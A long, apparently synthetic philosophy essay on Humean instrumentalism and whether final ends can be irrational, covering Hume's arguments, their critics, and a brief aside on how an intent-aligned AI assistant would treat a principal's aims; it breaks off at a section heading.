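# Humean instrumentalism and whether anyone's final ends can be irrational

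## What it means to call an end irrational

Humean instrumentalism is a view about practical reason, the capacity people use to work out what to do. On this view, reason can assess a person's beliefs and choice of means, but never their final ends, the things they want for their own sake. The view is named after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, though later writers hold it more clearly than he did. Its critics think some ends are irrational even when they don't depend on a false belief, and they usually argue from an imaginary person who wants something very strange.

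Antti Kauppinen's *Rationality as the Rule of Reason* describes one such person, Cecile, who must choose between an operation today, with five minutes of mild pain, and one tomorrow, with an hour of agony. She knows this, and she knows that tomorrow she will wish she had gone in today. She books tomorrow's operation anyway, because tomorrow is a Tuesday and she thinks she has no reason to avoid pain on future Tuesdays. Kauppinen took this pattern of concern from Derek Parfit.

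It is hard to say what mistake Cecile is making, crazy as her choice seems. Suppose the two operations work equally well. She has the facts about the pain right, and booking tomorrow is a good way to get what she wants, since she only wants to avoid pain on days other than Tuesday. Kauppinen also stipulates that neither her intention nor the beliefs behind it conflict with anything else in her mind. A critic might reply that she has one false belief, that Tuesday's agony gives her no reason to avoid it. But that belief is false only if agony gives people reasons regardless of what they care about, which a Humean denies.

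### Final ends and reasons

A final end is something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental end is something they want only because it helps bring about something else they want. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) describes a chain in which someone may want medical treatment only to get healthy, want health only to finish a great work of art, and want to finish it only to win fame after death. If they want the fame for itself, it is their final end. Pleasure can be an instrumental end too. Parfit imagines a power-hungry businessman who sunbathes on his doctor's advice and wants the enjoyment only because never relaxing would harm his health, and with it his pursuit of wealth and power.

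An end is final because of its present role, not its history. In *Irrational Desires*, Donald Hubin (1991) imagines a woman who associates turning on a tap with the pleasure of a cool drink so strongly that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake. She first wanted to do this as a means to drinking, but it has become a final end (Hubin's term is "basic desire"). The difference matters because instrumental ends are easy to correct. A woman who wants to turn the tap only to get a drink loses her reason once she learns that the water is off, but the same news changes nothing for the woman who just wants to turn taps.

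A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action or attitude, whether or not it motivates the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax would reduce child obesity is a normative reason for a finance minister to introduce it. A corrupt minister might introduce it to enrich her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That would be her motivating reason, the consideration she acts on, but it doesn't count in favour of the tax. A normative reason can also be outweighed. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, even if the embarrassment it would cause is a stronger reason to keep quiet.

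Parfit adds that reasons depend on the facts, while the rationality of a desire or act depends on the person's beliefs. A hotel guest who wrongly believes the building is on fire may be rational to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to jump. A mistake like his can't explain Cecile's choice, because she knows how much each operation will hurt.

### Coherence and having a reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) separates two questions that people may have in mind when they ask what it would be rational to do. One is what would make a person's actions and attitudes fit together. The other is what the person has reason to do, which is what people normally ask when they deliberate or give advice.

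A person is coherent when their beliefs, desires and intentions fit together, whatever their content. The standard failure is means-end incoherence, in which a person intends an end, believes they will achieve it only if they intend a certain means, and doesn't intend the means. Another of Kauppinen's characters, Beate, intends to buy shoes today and believes she must leave right now to do so, but doesn't intend to leave.

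We can see that something has gone wrong with Beate without having an opinion about shoes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) makes the same point about medical school. To judge whether someone has good reason to go, an adviser would need to know their chances, the costs and whether they would enjoy being a doctor. The adviser would need none of this to find fault with someone who intends to go, believes that the entrance exam is compulsory and doesn't intend to sit it.

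A choice can be coherent without the person having any reason to make it. Bernard Williams (1979), in *Internal and External Reasons*, imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. Mixing it with tonic and drinking it fits everything he believes and wants, but it would be very odd to say that he has a reason to drink it. Coherence can also be merely local, when a choice fits one intention but conflicts with what the person wants overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality describes a smoker who wants health above all but intends, out of habit, to have a cigarette, and so intends to light up.

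Incoherence also doesn't prove that the person had a reason to take the means. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, adapted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on structural rationality, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires a cleaver, but doesn't intend to use one. If this incoherence meant that Jo had a strong reason to use the cleaver, anyone could create strong reasons for an atrocity just by intending to commit it. Darwall says that Jo breaks a requirement of coherence, but that this implies nothing about Jo's reasons.

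Philosophers disagree about which kind of failure to call "irrational". T. M. Scanlon, whom Kauppinen quotes, thinks people are most clearly irrational when what they want, intend or believe doesn't match their own judgments. That description fits Anna, the other patient in Kauppinen's paper. She faces five minutes of mild pain today or seven tomorrow, and believes she has most reason to choose today, but intends to go tomorrow. It doesn't fit Cecile, whose intention matches her judgment. Kauppinen agrees with Parfit that in the ordinary sense of the word Anna can't be irrational if Cecile isn't, because Cecile's choice is much more foolish.

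That's probably right about ordinary speech, but it doesn't settle the question that matters, which is whether Cecile has a decisive reason to go in today. Someone who reserves the word "irrational" for incoherence can still think that she has such a reason and is ignoring it.

### Desire-based and value-based theories

On a desire-based theory, all reasons for action depend on what the person wants, or would want under stated conditions such as being better informed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go because Ronnie wants to dance. On a value-based theory, some things are worth wanting or avoiding whatever anyone wants. On this view, the fact that one of two ordeals would be more painful is by itself a reason to prefer the other. Parfit later called these views subjectivism and objectivism.

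Humean and value-based theories agree about most ordinary cases, which is partly why it takes odd ones to test them. Parfit, who holds a value-based theory, points out that people mostly want things that are in some way worth having, and that getting what one wants often brings pleasure. So a value-based theorist can also say that Ronnie has a reason to go to the party, namely that he'll enjoy it.

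Desire-based and value-based theories of what a person ought to do have different implications when someone wants something worthless or terrible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality describes a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. His intention to press the button is fully coherent. If what he ought to do depends only on his strongest present desires, he ought to press it, but on a value-based theory he presumably ought not to.

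Cecile's case divides the theories in the same way. A value-based theorist can hold that the agony itself gives her a strong reason to go in today. On the simplest desire-based theory, which counts only what she wants now, she has no such reason. More complex desire-based theories may give her one, but it matters a great deal whether they can do so without relying on value-based assumptions.

### Immoral, imprudent, unusual, unintelligible

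An end can be bad in many ways without being irrational. Williams thinks we might sensibly call someone who won't act as we think they should "inconsiderate, or cruel, or selfish, or imprudent". But he calls it "bluff" to suggest that they are also irrational when deliberating from what they already care about wouldn't lead them to act differently. The madman's plan is monstrous, and we can say so without deciding whether it is irrational. A wrong act can also be irrational. If someone breaks a promise knowing that the retaliation will wreck a project of their own, the act is wrong, but it is irrational because it damages their project.

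Imprudence is harder to separate from irrationality, because neglecting one's own future looks like a textbook case of it. But acting against one's own interests can't be enough to make a choice irrational. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Richard Yetter Chappell retells Parfit's story of a person who chooses a painful death to save several others, thinking clearly and knowing that the choice is worse for them and that they could have lived on without remorse. It's hard to see this choice as irrational. The story also shows that a desire-based theory isn't a form of egoism, since what people want may have little to do with their own good. Chappell still holds that gross imprudence tends to strike people as irrational, and he counts this against desire-based theories.

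Williams considers a man who needs medicine but has no interest in preserving his health. On Williams's account, the man has no reason to take the medicine if his lack of interest doesn't stem from a false belief and no amount of deliberation from his other motives would remove it. Williams acknowledges that anyone could rarely know that both conditions hold. People who insist that such a man has a reason to take his medicine may well be assuming that at some level he must want to be well.

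An unusual end is just a rare one. Dying for strangers is rare too, so rarity can't be the fault.

Calling an end irrational can also mean that it is unintelligible. The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe argued that wanting something requires seeing it "under the aspect of some good", a condition that *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes from her book *Intention*. Her best-known example is a person who wants a saucer of mud. Hubin fills in the story with a woman he names Scarlet. If Scarlet thinks that holding the mud protects her from poltergeists, her desire is instrumental and rests on a false belief. If the mud comes from her old home and reminds her of it, she is easy to understand. If she wants it for no further reason, she is baffling. Hubin replies that this only describes how well other people can understand her, and that she still has a reason to hold the mud. He adds that nobody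 can give a further reason for wanting to avoid pain either, and that this desire merely has a familiar explanation in the psychology and physiology that almost all humans share. A value-based theorist will disagree about pain, because on that theory what pain is like is itself the reason to avoid it.

Hubin also states the disputed charge more exactly than most, as the claim that a final end is defective apart from its effects, so defective that it does nothing to make acting on it rational. Wanting to watch the late show every night might be irrational if it kept a person from things that mattered more to them, but that is a complaint about the desire's effects. Hubin thinks the charge is false of every end a person could possibly achieve.

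The answer matters for AI assistants. An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal, the person or body it acts for, wants it to do. Suppose an intent-aligned assistant handles Cecile's bookings and may correct her mistakes but not replace her aims. If she had misread the leaflet and thought tomorrow's operation was the mild one, pointing this out would clearly be a correction. If she has understood everything and still wants tomorrow's operation, whether there is anything to correct depends on whether a final end can be a mistake, and by whose standards.

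### Three claims that pass as Humean

Philosophers often attribute to Humeans the thesis that instrumental rationality is the only kind of practical rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject shows how many things this could mean. Three of them matter most:

- All reasons for action come from desires.
- Means-end coherence is the only requirement of practical reason.
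- All deliberation is about means.

The claim about reasons is the desire-based theory, and it is the one that Cecile and the madman put under pressure.

The claim that rationality requires only means-end coherence has trouble even with ordinary cases. Anna believes she ought to go in today but doesn't intend to, which looks incoherent even though she hasn't failed to take a means to any end. It also seems incoherent to intend two things while believing that doing one rules out the other. A Humean can accept these extra requirements without giving up much, since none of them condemns a final end for its content. Kantians also accept means-end coherence, but they think reason requires people to act morally too, so the claim is distinctively Humean only in saying that rationality requires nothing more.

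Williams ties every reason to the agent's existing motivations, but he denies that all practical reasoning looks for the causal means to an end. He notes that people also deliberate when they work out how to fit several aims into the time they have, decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to them, or settle what would make for an entertaining evening. Imagination can change the aims themselves, since a person who pictures in detail what they have been hoping for may stop wanting it. The claim that people deliberate only about means must therefore be weakened to the claim that deliberation never measures a final end against a standard independent of what the person cares about. A desire-based theorist does seem bound to accept this weaker claim.

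All three claims allow some criticism of ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* explains that many Humeans will criticise one end in light of a person's other ends. For example, a desire for leisure may get in the way of professional success that the same person wants more. These Humeans can criticise a person's ends unless the ends fit together and the person knows the facts, as Cecile does.

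Hume himself may not have held any of the three. According to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he may well have been sceptical about practical reason in all its forms, including the rule that people should take the means to their ends.

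## Hume's argument that reason cannot condemn a passion

Whether or not Hume was an instrumentalist himself, instrumentalists get their most famous argument from a few pages of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume attacks the idea that reason and passion conflict and that people should follow reason. By "passions" he means roughly what people now call emotions, feelings and desires, so a person's final ends depend on their passions. He sets out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and that it can never oppose a passion.

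Hume has two main arguments, one about what causes people to act and the other about which states of mind can be true or false.

### The argument from motivation

Hume thinks there are only two kinds of reasoning. Demonstrative reasoning traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and probable reasoning uses experience to work out causes and effects. If neither can move a person to act, then reason alone can't.

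Hume's example of demonstrative reasoning is a merchant adding up his accounts. The merchant can work out what single payment would settle a debt, but he does the arithmetic only because he wants to pay. Mathematics therefore affects what people do only by informing their beliefs about causes and effects.

Causal reasoning seems closer to action. When people expect pleasure or pain from something, they feel drawn or averse to it, and they come to care about whatever they think would cause or prevent it. Someone who dreads toothache and learns that a dentist can prevent it will probably come to want an appointment. Her reasoning has changed what she does, but in Hume's words "the impulse arises not from reason, but is only directed by it". If she didn't care about toothache or dentists, learning that a dentist can prevent toothache wouldn't make her want an appointment.

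Hume then infers that reason can't oppose a passion either. Only a contrary impulse can oppose a passion, and anything that could produce that impulse could also move a person when no passion stood in the way. Reason can't move anyone by itself, so it can't produce the contrary impulse. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". The word "ought" is odd, since there is no point in forbidding what can't happen. Mattey suggests in *Notes on Hume’s Treatise* that Hume may only mean that we ought to consider reason a slave.

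One problem with this argument is that its opening premise, that all reasoning is mathematical or causal, assumes there is no distinct practical reasoning. Millgram (1995) points out in *Was Hume a Humean?* that people who believe in practical reasoning will say it is a third kind.

The other problem comes from Hume's own account of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy*, an earlier part of the *Treatise* seems to say plainly that beliefs about future pleasure and pain cause motivating passions. Hume also holds that only experience can tell us what causes what, so he can't consistently rule out in advance that a belief might move someone. He may mean only that an action is never the logical conclusion of reasoning. That claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open whether reason can oppose a passion.

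### Motivation and justification

Even if Hume's argument shows that reason alone cannot move anyone to act, it doesn't follow that reason cannot find fault with a passion. A proofreader can find a mistake in a printed book even though it is too late to correct it.

Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, argues that doubts about whether reason can motivate people always rest on a prior doubt about whether reason places any requirements on what they do. Consider Cecile, who books an hour of agony for tomorrow because tomorrow is a Tuesday. If reason requires people to care about future agony whatever day it falls on, Cecile's indifference shows only that she isn't fully rational. So a Humean can't cite her indifference as evidence that there is no such requirement. Similarly, people sometimes fail to accept a conclusion that plainly follows from what they believe, and nobody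 takes this as evidence against logic.

This leaves open whether reason requires anything of Cecile. To show that it doesn't, Hume needs an argument that passions aren't the kind of thing reason can assess, and he gives one in his next paragraph.

### The argument from representation

A passion, Hume writes, is "an original existence", by which he means that it isn't a copy of anything. The belief that a bottle contains gin represents the bottle as being a certain way, and it is false if the bottle contains petrol. Anger, he thinks, represents nothing. An angry person is simply in a certain state, as they are when they are thirsty, or sick, or more than five feet tall. The argument runs:

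1. Reason concerns only truth and falsehood.
2. Only something that represents can be true or false, because truth is the agreement of a copy with what it copies.
3. Passions represent nothing.
4. So no passion can be contrary to reason.

This argument doesn't depend on what motivates people, so Korsgaard's objection doesn't apply to it. If it is sound, no final end, including Cecile's, can conflict with reason or agree with it, because an end would have to represent something to do either.

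Many readers have found the third step incredible, because people are usually angry *at* someone. Qu cites some of them in *The Simple Duality*. Terence Penelhum read the passage as a "wildly implausible" denial that passions have objects, Annette Baier called it "one very silly paragraph", and Robert Fogelin called it a "disaster". Hume himself says elsewhere in the same book that the object of pride is always oneself and the object of love or hatred is always another person.

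Qu defends Hume by arguing that a state of mind can be directed at something without representing it. For Hume, one thing represents another only if it resembles and ultimately derives from it. Anger at John is directed at him but doesn't resemble him. Hume's argument needs only the claim that passions aren't copies, so he can admit that they have objects. Qu concedes that, on this reading, Hume's comparison of being angry to being thirsty or tall is awkward and misleading. *The Myth of Original Existence*, a 2002 paper, also observes that Hume never says that passions contain no ideas.

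This makes Hume consistent, but it ties the argument to his theory that representing is copying, which has its own problems. Mattey notices one about beliefs. Strictly, Hume thinks that ideas copy sensory impressions, which are also original existences. If original existences represent nothing, it is hard to see how a belief could represent the world by copying them.

Millgram thinks this theory drove Hume to the third step. Hume treated thoughts as something like mental pictures. What a picture depicts settles all its details, so only its brightness (Hume's word is "vivacity") can distinguish believing in a golden mountain from merely imagining one. Sensations are brighter than beliefs, which are brighter than fancies, but desire doesn't fit anywhere on this scale. More evidence for the golden mountain brightens the picture, but this produces a firmer belief, not a wish to own the mountain.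 To avoid this problem, Hume said that desires aren't pictures at all.

In an appendix to the *Treatise*, Hume withdrew the claim that two ideas of the same object can differ only in vivacity. The representation argument doesn't appear in his later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, and Millgram takes its absence as circumstantial evidence that the argument depended on the withdrawn claim. He concludes that philosophers who reject the picture theory, as nearly all now do, can't use Hume's argument.

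Defenders of Hume's argument can try to rebuild it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality states the key premise without mentioning pictures: beliefs aim to represent the world correctly, and passions and intentions don't. That is much more plausible. The weak step is then the first one, because it isn't obvious that reason concerns only truth and falsehood. A person may be terrified of a spider that she knows to be harmless. Her fear isn't false, and she has no false belief about the spider, but many people would call the fear unreasonable. Hume's first step rules this out without an argument. Millgram makes the same complaint, on the grounds that anyone who takes practical reasoning seriously thinks reason also covers arriving correctly at new desires and intentions.

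### Do desires represent their objects as good?

A critic might also reject the third step by saying that to want something is for it to seem good in some way. Anscombe's remark about wanting things "under the aspect of some good" suggests a view like this. If the view is right, Scarlet's saucer of mud seems good to her, and if the mud isn't good at all, her desire is mistaken.

Some desires probably don't work this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the related claim that nobody can will an end without taking it to be good, and gives the counterexample of people who pursue an end against their better judgment while seeing nothing good in it.

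Even if every desire does present its object as good, Hume can reply that reason still cannot condemn the desire. If the apparent goodness is a belief that accompanies the desire, any fault lies in the belief, as he already allows. If it is part of the desire itself, it might resemble an optical illusion. Someone who has measured two lines and knows they are equal may still see one as longer. Her experience is inaccurate, but she isn't irrational for having it. The critic would have to show that a misleading desire is more like a bad belief than like an illusion.

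The critic would also have to say what makes a desire inaccurate. In Cecile's case, the critic would again answer that agony is bad for her regardless of what she cares about, and a Humean denies this.

### False judgments behind a passion

Hume allows people to call a passion unreasonable in two cases. One is when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, as in Mattey's example of fearing a ghost. The other is when a person acting on a passion chooses means that won't achieve the end, because they have misjudged causes and effects. Hume adds that even in these cases, strictly speaking, the judgment is unreasonable and not the passion.

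This test can apply to some final ends. Suppose a widow wants to speak to her husband's ghost, and wants this for its own sake. Her end isn't a means to anything, so no discovery about causes and effects would undermine it. But it presupposes that the ghost exists, and Hume can say that she is mistaken about that.

Hume says that passions yield "without any opposition" as soon as people discover the mistake behind them. If he longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, his longing stops when someone convinces him that it isn't. Millgram makes the fruit a persimmon, which tastes chalky when unripe. He reads Hume as only describing how human psychology happens to work. It is useful for desires to follow beliefs in this way, and Millgram suggests that evolution would favour it, but reason doesn't demand it. On this reading, a person who still wanted to eat the persimmon after learning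 that it was unripe wouldn't be making a mistake, and neither would someone who still wanted to walk to the shop after remembering that it had no ripe ones.

Desires sometimes outlive the beliefs that produced them, as with Hubin's woman who wants to turn on taps for its own sake. On Hume's view, there is then nothing left for reason to correct.

### The three preferences

Hume illustrates his conclusion with three preferences that he says are not contrary to reason:

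- preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger
- choosing his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness
- preferring what he acknowledges to be his own lesser good to his greater good.

The first preference is extremely selfish and the second is extremely generous, so Hume clearly isn't saying that reason favours self-interest. The third is the closest to Cecile's. The word "acknowledged" rules out the possibility that the person has misjudged what is good for them. Hume says that people often knowingly act against their interest, and that a trivial good in the right circumstances can produce a stronger desire than a great one, just as a well-placed one-pound weight can lift a hundred pounds.

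Jean Hampton read the third preference differently. According to Finlay's *Against All Reason?* (2009), she took a person's "greater good" to be the means to the end they prefer more. On this reading, Hume is describing people who don't take the means to their ends, and Hampton has to accuse him of contradicting himself about whether this can happen. Finlay thinks her reading is uncharitable, and it does seem more natural to take "greater good" to mean what is good for the person.

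The three preferences are consequences of Hume's argument rather than support for it, and a reader who is sure that the first one is insane can take it as evidence that a premise is false. But Hume claims only that the understanding can "neither justify nor condemn" a passion that involves no false judgment, so he isn't recommending any of these preferences. He can also call the first one wicked, because he thinks that moral criticism comes from sentiment.

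In *'Reason'*, Broome applies the distinction between rationality and reasons to the scratched finger. Hume's remark is about rationality, whereas saying that someone called David has no reason not to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger means that nothing counts against his preference. A value-based theorist could agree with Hume that David needn't be irrational and still insist that billions of deaths give him an overwhelming reason to put up with a scratch.

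In another way, Hume's claim is stronger than the views named after him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a desire-based theorist can call it unreasonable for a person to choose total ruin if this would frustrate what they most want, but Hume would not call the choice unreasonable even then.

### Calm passions

If reason can't oppose passion, Hume has to explain why people so often feel that it does. A person who wants to hit someone but stops to think seems to be using reason to control anger.

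According to Hume, some passions are so calm that people mistake them for reason. Reasoning usually produces no noticeable emotion, and some desires produce so little that we know them more by their effects than by how they feel. His examples are instincts such as benevolence, resentment, love of life and kindness to children, and a general desire for good and aversion to evil. A passion that is calm at one time can be violent at another, as resentment is when someone has just been injured. When calm passions prevail over violent ones, people call it strength of mind. Mattey quotes a later work in which Hume says that a man who works hard "from reason" really acts from a calm desire for riches.

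This would explain why Cecile seems irrational. Nearly everyone has a steady, quiet aversion to future pain. On Hume's account, they mistake this aversion for a demand of reason, and then accuse Cecile of ignoring reason.

But the explanation helps only if Hume's other arguments succeed. A value-based theorist can agree that a calm aversion to pain gets people to the dentist, and add that the aversion is a response to a good reason, which is how much the pain would hurt. Introspection can't settle which view is right, because Hume himself says that calm passions and reasoning don't feel obviously different.

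### Was Hume an instrumentalist?

An instrumentalist thinks that reason requires people to take the means to their ends. Hampton, Millgram and Korsgaard all came to think that Hume rejected even this, and that he was a sceptic about practical reason in every form. (Millgram notes that Korsgaard's 1986 paper still gave Hume an instrumentalist view.)

Millgram argues that the two arguments would rule out instrumental reasoning too. If reasoning can never have a practical conclusion, it can't have an instrumental one. If passions and volitions can't be contrary to reason because they represent nothing, neither can the volition of someone who ignores the means to their end. He adds that instrumentalism doesn't fit the image of reason as a slave. Slaves don't give their masters orders, but on an instrumentalist view, reason can require someone who wants a persimmon to also want to go to the shop,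 and they are irrational if they don't.

Defenders of the instrumentalist reading sometimes stress Hume's claim that reason *alone* can't move people, which might leave room for reasoning that starts from a desire. Millgram replies that nearly all reasoning needs premises, and that an instrumentalist counts desires among the premises of practical reasoning, so needing a desire wouldn't show that anything besides reason was at work.

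Some philosophers find the sceptical view too implausible to attribute to Hume. Nicholas Sturgeon wrote that his respect for Hume's intellect made it hard to believe that Hume took the view seriously. Millgram thinks this is a bad way to read anyone, because readers who correct a philosopher's strangest views never learn from them. Finlay accepts that Hume was a sceptic and defends him, arguing that reason contains no rule requiring people to take the means to their ends. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubted that this was Hume's view but thought Finlay's argument deserved serious attention.

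Kieran Setiya rejects both readings. He starts from Hume's claim that reason doesn't lead people to infer effects from causes. Hume never suggests that people should give up such inferences. Similarly, when Hume denies that reason produces our motives, he needn't mean that all ways of deciding what to do are equally good. He uses "reason" narrowly, for the discovery of truth and falsehood, and has other standards for practical thinking. On Setiya's reading, these are the standards of virtue, and Hume's virtues include prudence, temperance and industry. A person who efficiently pursues a vicious end is then thinking badly about what to do, which no instrumentalist would say. In *Instrumentelle Rationalität und Skeptizismus*, Persu compares Setiya's interpretation with Hampton's and sides with Setiya.

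On this reading, Hume could criticise Cecile after all, as imprudent. According to Persu, Hampton answers that to call someone imprudent is not to say that they have made a mistake, and that the idea of a mistake is central to the charge of irrationality. *Hume and practical reason* objects that sceptical readers like Hampton start from Kantian assumptions about what practical reason must be, and then fault Hume because his theory has no practical reason of that kind.

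The sceptical reading seems right about how the *Treatise* uses "reason", since the representation argument covers volitions as well as desires. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hume never says whether ignoring the known means to one's end is contrary to reason. This failure isn't among his three examples, and the representation argument is missing from his later *Enquiry*. Setiya may also be right that Hume had standards for practical thinking under a name other than "reason". None of these readings has Hume saying that reason itself condemns a final end.

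### The burning hotel and the road to Memphis

Hume's account handles the choice of means poorly, whichever reading is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from Broome in which a man intends to live and knows that his hotel is on fire. He also knows that he can escape only if he forms the intention to go through the open window. Yet he sits on the windowsill, singing happily, until the fire kills him.

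The man seems clearly irrational, but he has no false beliefs. He knows about the fire and the way out. Since Hume criticises passions and actions only when they rest on a false judgment, he has to say either that the man isn't irrational or that nobody could behave like this. Korsgaard points out that in more ordinary cases, rage, depression or grief can stop people from doing what they know their ends require.

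Finlay takes the second option and argues that this kind of incoherence is impossible, which would mean that the singing man doesn't really intend to live. *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* instead distinguishes the strength of a standing desire from the force it exerts at a given moment. The man's desire to live may be by far his strongest yet hardly move him while he sings. On this view, people can act irrationally by the standards of their own desires, and the theory remains Humean in spirit. But it assesses actions by something other than the truth of beliefs, so it can't rest on the representation argument.

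The opposite case is a driver who wants to get to Memphis and stays on 95N because he wrongly believes that he must. Hume would say that this false judgment makes his choice unreasonable, at least in the loose sense. But the driver isn't irrational, because his intentions fit his beliefs perfectly. If he had excellent evidence about the road, even his belief was reasonable.

So a false belief is neither necessary nor sufficient for irrationality. Most modern Humeans would want to call the man on the windowsill irrational but not the driver, and they can by requiring coherence, which doesn't condemn any final end for its content. But requiring coherence means giving up Hume's claim that only what is true or false can be contrary to reason, because the singing man's failure to intend to leave isn't false. That claim also protected Cecile's indifference to Tuesdays, so a Humean who gives it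 up needs another argument that her final ends are beyond criticism.

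## Whether a rule about means can be the only rule of practical reason

Most modern Humeans want to call the man on the burning windowsill irrational without calling anyone's final ends irrational. That leaves a rule about means as the only, or nearly the only, rule of practical reason. Critics doubt that such a rule could bind anyone on its own.

### What the rule demands

The instrumental rule forbids means-end incoherence, which means intending an end without intending a means that one believes one must intend now to achieve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the wording must be this precise. Someone who intends to go to Alaska needn't intend to fly, even if flying would get her there, because she may think the boat is cheaper. A dentist who expects an extraction to hurt needn't intend the pain, because she can pull the tooth without intending it to hurt, but she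 must intend to use her instruments. A new doctoral student needn't already intend to file the final paperwork if he trusts himself to do it when the time comes. The philosopher Joseph Raz infers that people may rarely get the chance to break the rule.

The rule covers intentions, not mere wants. Finlay imagines someone who values world peace but believes the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. It would be unreasonable to tell this person either to start killing or to stop valuing peace.

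People can also comply with the rule by giving up the end. Suppose a husband intends to give his wife a sapphire ring and discovers that he could only get one by stealing it. If everyone with an end ought to take the means, he ought to steal the ring. Finlay thinks this can't be right, and many philosophers avoid it by reading the rule as a ban on a combination of attitudes. The husband must not intend the gift and believe that it requires theft without also intending the theft. He can comply by deciding to give her something else.

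The rule forbids intending an end without intending the means one believes necessary, and any way of avoiding that combination satisfies it, so a person can comply by making things worse. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a woman intends to kill her boss and knows she ought to drop the plan. Instead she decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes is the only way to carry out the killing. She has gone against her own judgment and planned something terrible, yet she seems to have satisfied some requirement. The rule appeals to Humeans because it applies regardless of the merits of the end.

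### Korsgaard's argument that the rule can't stand alone

Korsgaard (1997) argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that a rule about means can't be the only rule of practical reason. Her premise is that a rule can guide people only if they can break it. She reads Hume as holding that a person's end is whatever they want most, and that what they do shows what they want most. On that view, nobody could fail to pursue their ends. A student who says she wants to finish her thesis but spends the day cleaning the oven must have wanted a clean oven more.

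A Humean has to distinguish a person's ends from what they actually pursue, or no one could fail to take the means to their ends. Korsgaard sees two ways to do this. The Humean could count as ends only what the person has reason to want, but that requires judging ends. Or the Humean could count what the person "really wants", as opposed to whatever tempts them at the moment, but would then have to add that people ought to pursue what they really want, which isn't a claim about means. Korsgaard concludes that reason can't require anyone to take the means to their ends unless it also requires them to have certain ends.

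Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, thinks the real worry here is about where reasons come from. Suppose the student asks why she should go to the library. She needs to go there to finish her thesis. But if nothing counts in favour of finishing the thesis, it is hard to see how anything could count in favour of the trip. Hubin states the puzzle as three claims that a Humean might seem to accept:

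1. Practical reason recommends things only as means to a person's ends.
2. An end can pass on reasons only if there are reasons for the end itself.
3. No end is rational or irrational in itself.

Together these imply that practical reason never recommends anything.

This is a good argument against anyone who holds only that reasons pass from ends to means, because on that view there would be no reasons to pass on. But desire-based theorists also think that wanting or valuing something gives a person a reason to bring it about. Korsgaard is right that this further claim isn't about means, so strictly speaking no desire-based theory is purely instrumental. Although the claim applies to everyone, it doesn't require anyone to have a particular end.

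Her argument is weaker against the rule read as a requirement of coherence. The husband can satisfy that rule by giving up his aim of getting the ring, so it doesn't require the theft, and it applies whether or not he is bound to pursue the ring. Consistency in belief works the same way. Someone who believes that every shop is shut shouldn't also believe that the baker's shop is open, even if nothing requires them to hold either belief. The Humean must still explain why incoherence matters.

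Philosophers have offered several explanations of what is wrong with being incoherent, that is, with intending an end but not the means it requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Way points to wasted effort, since a person who intends an end keeps checking their progress towards it even when they won't take a step it requires. Michael Bratman thinks that coherence is part of governing oneself, which people have a reason to do for its own sake. A Humean can't easily use Bratman's answer, because it assumes a reason that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Joseph Raz's answer suits a Humean better, because he treats incoherence as a sign that someone's rational capacities are working badly, much as misjudging distances is a sign of poor eyesight, and doesn't infer that the person has a reason to be coherent on every occasion. But people who notice their own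 incoherence usually feel that they have to change something, and Raz's account doesn't explain why they should.

### Hampton on the instrumental "ought"

Jean Hampton put the difficulty in terms of the word "ought". Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, such as "if you intend to go to law school, take the entrance test", from categorical ones, such as "if someone is drowning nearby, help". The instruction to take the test no longer applies if the person gives up on law school, but the instruction to help applies whatever the person wants. Many Humeans find categorical imperatives mysterious but see no problem with hypothetical ones.

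Hampton thought that the rule to take the means to one's ends was as hard to explain as the demands of morality. In a passage that Finlay quotes, she says that however much the hypothetical "ought" depends on a desire, "it is still not the same as a desire". If an applicant wants to be a lawyer, the claim that she ought to take the required test goes beyond the fact that she has this desire, and it is meant to hold even if she has no wish to be consistent. Some Humeans reply that evolution has given everyone a general desire to take the means to their ends. Finlay, who is on the Humean side, rejects this reply because people could have lacked such a desire, whereas the rule is meant to bind every rational agent. So anyone who accepts the rule accepts one demand that doesn't depend on desire, and can't dismiss moral demands just because they don't depend on desire.

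This removes a popular objection to categorical demands but gives no reason to believe in any particular one. It doesn't show, for instance, that reason forbids Cecile's indifference to pain on Tuesdays. Philippa Foot observed that a rule of etiquette applies to people whatever they want, and that they may still have no reason to follow it. A Humean could also reply that the same may be true of the instrumental rule.

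### Willing an end as a commitment

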